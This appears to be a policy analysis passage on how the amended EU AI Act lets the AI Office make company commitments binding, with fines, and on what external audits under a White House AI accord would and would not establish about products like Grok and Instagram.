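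The amended AI Act also gives companies a reason to promise more. A company under investigation by the AI Office can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case, fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. The Office must also publish the main content of its decision, so outsiders would have a dated text to test the product against. That would make such a commitment firmer than anything X said in January. The AI Office has only just gained this power over the nudification ban, so it is too early to know whether it will accept precise commitments or vague ones.

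### What would the White House audits check?

Ruberry describes the accord that technology leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 as self-regulatory. The standards its external auditors apply will determine what their audits can establish.

An audit of internal controls normally examines whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. An auditor might check whether someone with the authority to stop a launch reviewed the safety tests, or whether reports of misuse reached the right team. Such checks would be valuable at a company like xAI, where X's safety staff reportedly struggled to work out whom to contact. Auditors may also see records that outsiders can't, such as those showing how often a filter fails.

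Unless the standards go further, the audits would not show whether Instagram labels an AI image or whether Grok still puts real people in bikinis. A company with a permissive rule could pass by following it. But if the company then advertises that it passed, it is making a specific claim about the present, and the FTC can ask to see the audit.
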